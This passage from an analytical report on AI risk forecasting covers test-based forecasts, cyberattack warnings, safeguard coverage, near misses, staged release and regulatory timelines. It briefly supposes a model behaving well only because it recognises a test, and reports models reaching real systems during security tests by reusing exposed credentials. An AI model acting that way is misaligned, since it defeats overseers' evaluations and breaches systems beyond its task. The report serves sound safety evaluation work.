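The forecast's accuracy depends on how closely the test queries match real ones. The researchers hope that past queries will represent future ones for many kinds of risk, and suggest that developers build their tests from earlier usage or a small trial release. They also suggest repeating the forecast as real usage comes in, to show whether the trend is departing from a straight line. They leave it to future work to estimate each forecast's uncertainty and to check whether the test queries capture the most dangerous cases.

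The method would not work for Heron's browser upgrade, since nobody had asked the earlier version to act on websites. It would also fail if Heron behaved well only because it recognised the test.

Testers can instead search for queries that trigger a failure. This is a better guide to what a determined attacker could achieve, but it provides little information about how often ordinary users will encounter failures. A provider worried about both attacks and failures in ordinary use should use both methods, because they depend on different assumptions.

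### Harm that has not followed, or not yet

Even a perfect forecast of a model's abilities and behaviour wouldn't be enough to predict how much harm occurs. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform cyberattacks and cyberdefence within months. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that by September software makers were fixing flaws at record rates, but observers had not seen a comparable rise in attacks.

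In November the head of the NCSC, Richard Horne, still warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months. He noted that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a single month. Martin (2026) adds in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had still not observed a matching rise in attackers' use of such flaws.

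Several explanations fit these facts. Defenders may have fixed the flaws before criminals could use them. Criminals may be slow to change methods that already earn them money, or safeguards may have kept them from using the best models. The attacks may also have gone unnoticed, since a spy who steals documents has reason to hide the theft. Or the warnings may have been wrong.

Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, has given a reason to expect the rise to come later. An attacker's AI gets a clear signal when it succeeds, because the malicious program either runs or doesn't. Defenders' AI lacks such a signal, and its mistakes can shut down the system it is protecting, so a person has to approve each step. The argument that attackers will gain more from automation is plausible, but it doesn't help predict how many attacks there will be, or when.

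It will also be hard to tell whether the warnings were right, because "unprecedented" and "coming months" are too vague. An official could have said, for example, that there was a 60 percent chance of at least twice as many serious incidents in the first half of 2027 as in the first half of 2026. The outcome would then be known by summer 2027.

Forecasts of economic effects show the same gap between AI's capabilities and its effects. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and they were right, even though they had underestimated the models. People have to adopt a technology, reorganise their work around it and find a reason to pay for it, which takes longer than training the next model. Criminals face some of the same delays, so a provider that expects damage to jump as soon as test scores do will probably predict it too early.

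The quantitative models of cybercrime described earlier are also difficult to check against events. Murray and colleagues assumed that criminals could use AI models without safeguards, so losses lower than they estimated could mean either that their cybercrime model was wrong or that safeguards worked.

### Comparing assessments with incidents

The most direct way to test a risk assessment after something has gone wrong is to compare its description of the danger with what happened. Companies have published very few such comparisons, so a provider has almost no basis for setting the part of its safety margin that depends on past accuracy.

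After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI ran a rare test of whether the safeguards on its products at the time would have stopped it. OpenAI believes they would have. This is useful evidence, but the company was checking its own work against an attack whose details it already knew. The safeguards might do worse against an attack that takes a different route.

The more important lesson is that those safeguards weren't protecting the models in question, which were taking part in a security test. A provider therefore has to predict both how well a safeguard works and how much of the model's activity it covers. Suppose that Heron's filters stop 95 percent of attacks wherever they run, but that 10 percent of attacks come through a channel where someone has switched them off. The share that gets through is

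0.9 × 5% + 10% = 14.5%,

nearly three times the 5 percent that the provider would report from tests of the filters alone. Improving the filters to 99 percent would help less than switching them on everywhere. Coverage was also the weak point in Anthropic's contractor conversations.

OpenAI's incident was one of several. Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests over the summer. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords or other credentials. To predict these cases, the companies needed to ask whether a model would go outside its task and whether the test environment would contain it. A forecast of how well a model discovers unknown flaws would have helped little.

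OpenAI's simulation of its incident and the UK institute's simulations, both described earlier, were done carefully but produced different predictions about GPT-6 Astra's behaviour because they used different situations. Only records of real use can show which predictions were more accurate.

Predictions about misuse safeguards also go out of date because attackers learn. Astra's published refusal rate measures its performance against the attacks available to OpenAI before release. The company plans a round-the-clock team to deal with new attacks, which suggests it doesn't expect the rate to stay the same.

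### Prevented harm and false alarms

Suppose that Heron's provider warns of a serious attack and spends heavily on safeguards, and no attack occurs over the next year. Supporters of the safeguards will say that they worked, and critics will say that there was never any danger. The absence of an attack is consistent with both explanations.

Some invented figures show how little such a year proves. The provider starts out thinking it equally likely that Heron is dangerous or harmless. If Heron is dangerous, the chance of a serious attack within a year is 80 percent without safeguards and 10 percent with them. If it is harmless, the chance is 2 percent either way. After a year with safeguards and no attack, the probability that Heron is dangerous is

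(0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.98) ≈ 48 percent.

The provider began at 50 percent, so it has learned almost nothing. A year without incidents would have lowered the figure to 17 percent if there had been no safeguards, but no responsible company would run that experiment.

The provider can look for evidence that distinguishes the two explanations. It can read a sample of blocked requests to see whether they came from people planning real attacks. The number of blocked requests is a poor measure by itself, because safeguards also block some legitimate work. The provider can also give the unprotected model to trusted testers and see whether they could have carried out the attack the provider feared. If a rival releases a similar model with weaker safeguards and criminals don't use it, that counts against the warning, though the rival's customers may differ.

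Near misses may be the best evidence. If someone got past Heron's filters and obtained a working attack program but was caught before using it, the danger was real even though nobody was harmed. But a company will find near misses only if it keeps records and has people read them.

After a few years without a disaster, a finance director will ask why the company still pays for monitoring that never seems to find a problem. If the safety team can point only to that record, it will probably lose the argument, whether or not the monitoring was necessary.

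### How much weight to put on forecasts

There is a reasonable case for planning by forecasts. Median predictions for 2025 were mostly close. Todd suggests that, in hindsight, anyone who took what company leaders expected within six months and assumed it would take six to 18 months would have done pretty well. A provider can plan with a range like that. Hiring specialists, building filters and securing a data centre take months, so a provider that waits for a model to reach a tier before starting will be late.

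The opposing argument is that forecasts fail where an assessor most needs them. The median forecast for 2025 was furthest off on hacking, and the institute's hardest network was breached sooner than its designers expected. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress could slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically by 2030. If forecasts are this unreliable, a provider should shift effort from predicting the next model to limiting the harm from wrong predictions.

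The two views lead to different recommendations mainly because they concern different decisions. A forecast is reliable enough for deciding when to begin preparing. Heron's provider, which estimates three to 13 months, should have the next tier's safeguards ready after three. If the tier takes 13 months to arrive, the provider will have paid for ten months of protection it didn't need, which is a tolerable mistake. But the forecast is not reliable enough to justify leaving out a test or reducing the safety margin, because a mistake there could let a dangerous model through.

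Releasing a model in stages can let a provider observe rare failures instead of predicting them. If a failure occurs once in a million conversations, a first stage of three million conversations has a 95 percent chance of producing at least one case. The provider would expect about three cases in that stage, compared with 100 if it went straight to 100 million conversations. If its monitoring recognises only half of the failures, it needs six million conversations for the same chance of detecting one, and about six people are affected. Better monitoring therefore allows a shorter first stage.

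Staged release is a bad way to discover whether a model helps terrorists, since a single case could be a catastrophe. The first users are often vetted companies, whose behaviour is a poor guide to what criminals will try later. A provider also can't go back to an earlier stage once people have downloaded the model. In these cases, providers have to rely on tests before release and a generous safety margin.

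Providers also have a motive to forecast slow progress. Under the Code they may not simply go ahead if they can foresee a risk soon becoming unacceptable, so forecasting a later date saves them money now. The best remedy is to check later whether the forecast dates were right. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wanted the AI Office to set up a technical foresight unit. In their statement, which Zacherl reprints, they wrote that nobody there had the job of scanning the frontier of AI development and working out what it meant for the office.

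Such a unit could begin with the timelines that providers already have to send. A single company produces perhaps four a year, one for each specified risk, which is too few to judge its skill. Fifteen companies would produce 60. If each timeline gave a range that the company was 90 percent sure of, about 54 of the 60 ranges should contain the right date. If only 40 did, the office would have grounds to ask every provider for wider ranges and larger margins. It would have to take into account that one unexpected advance in training could make all 15 companies' predictions wrong at once.
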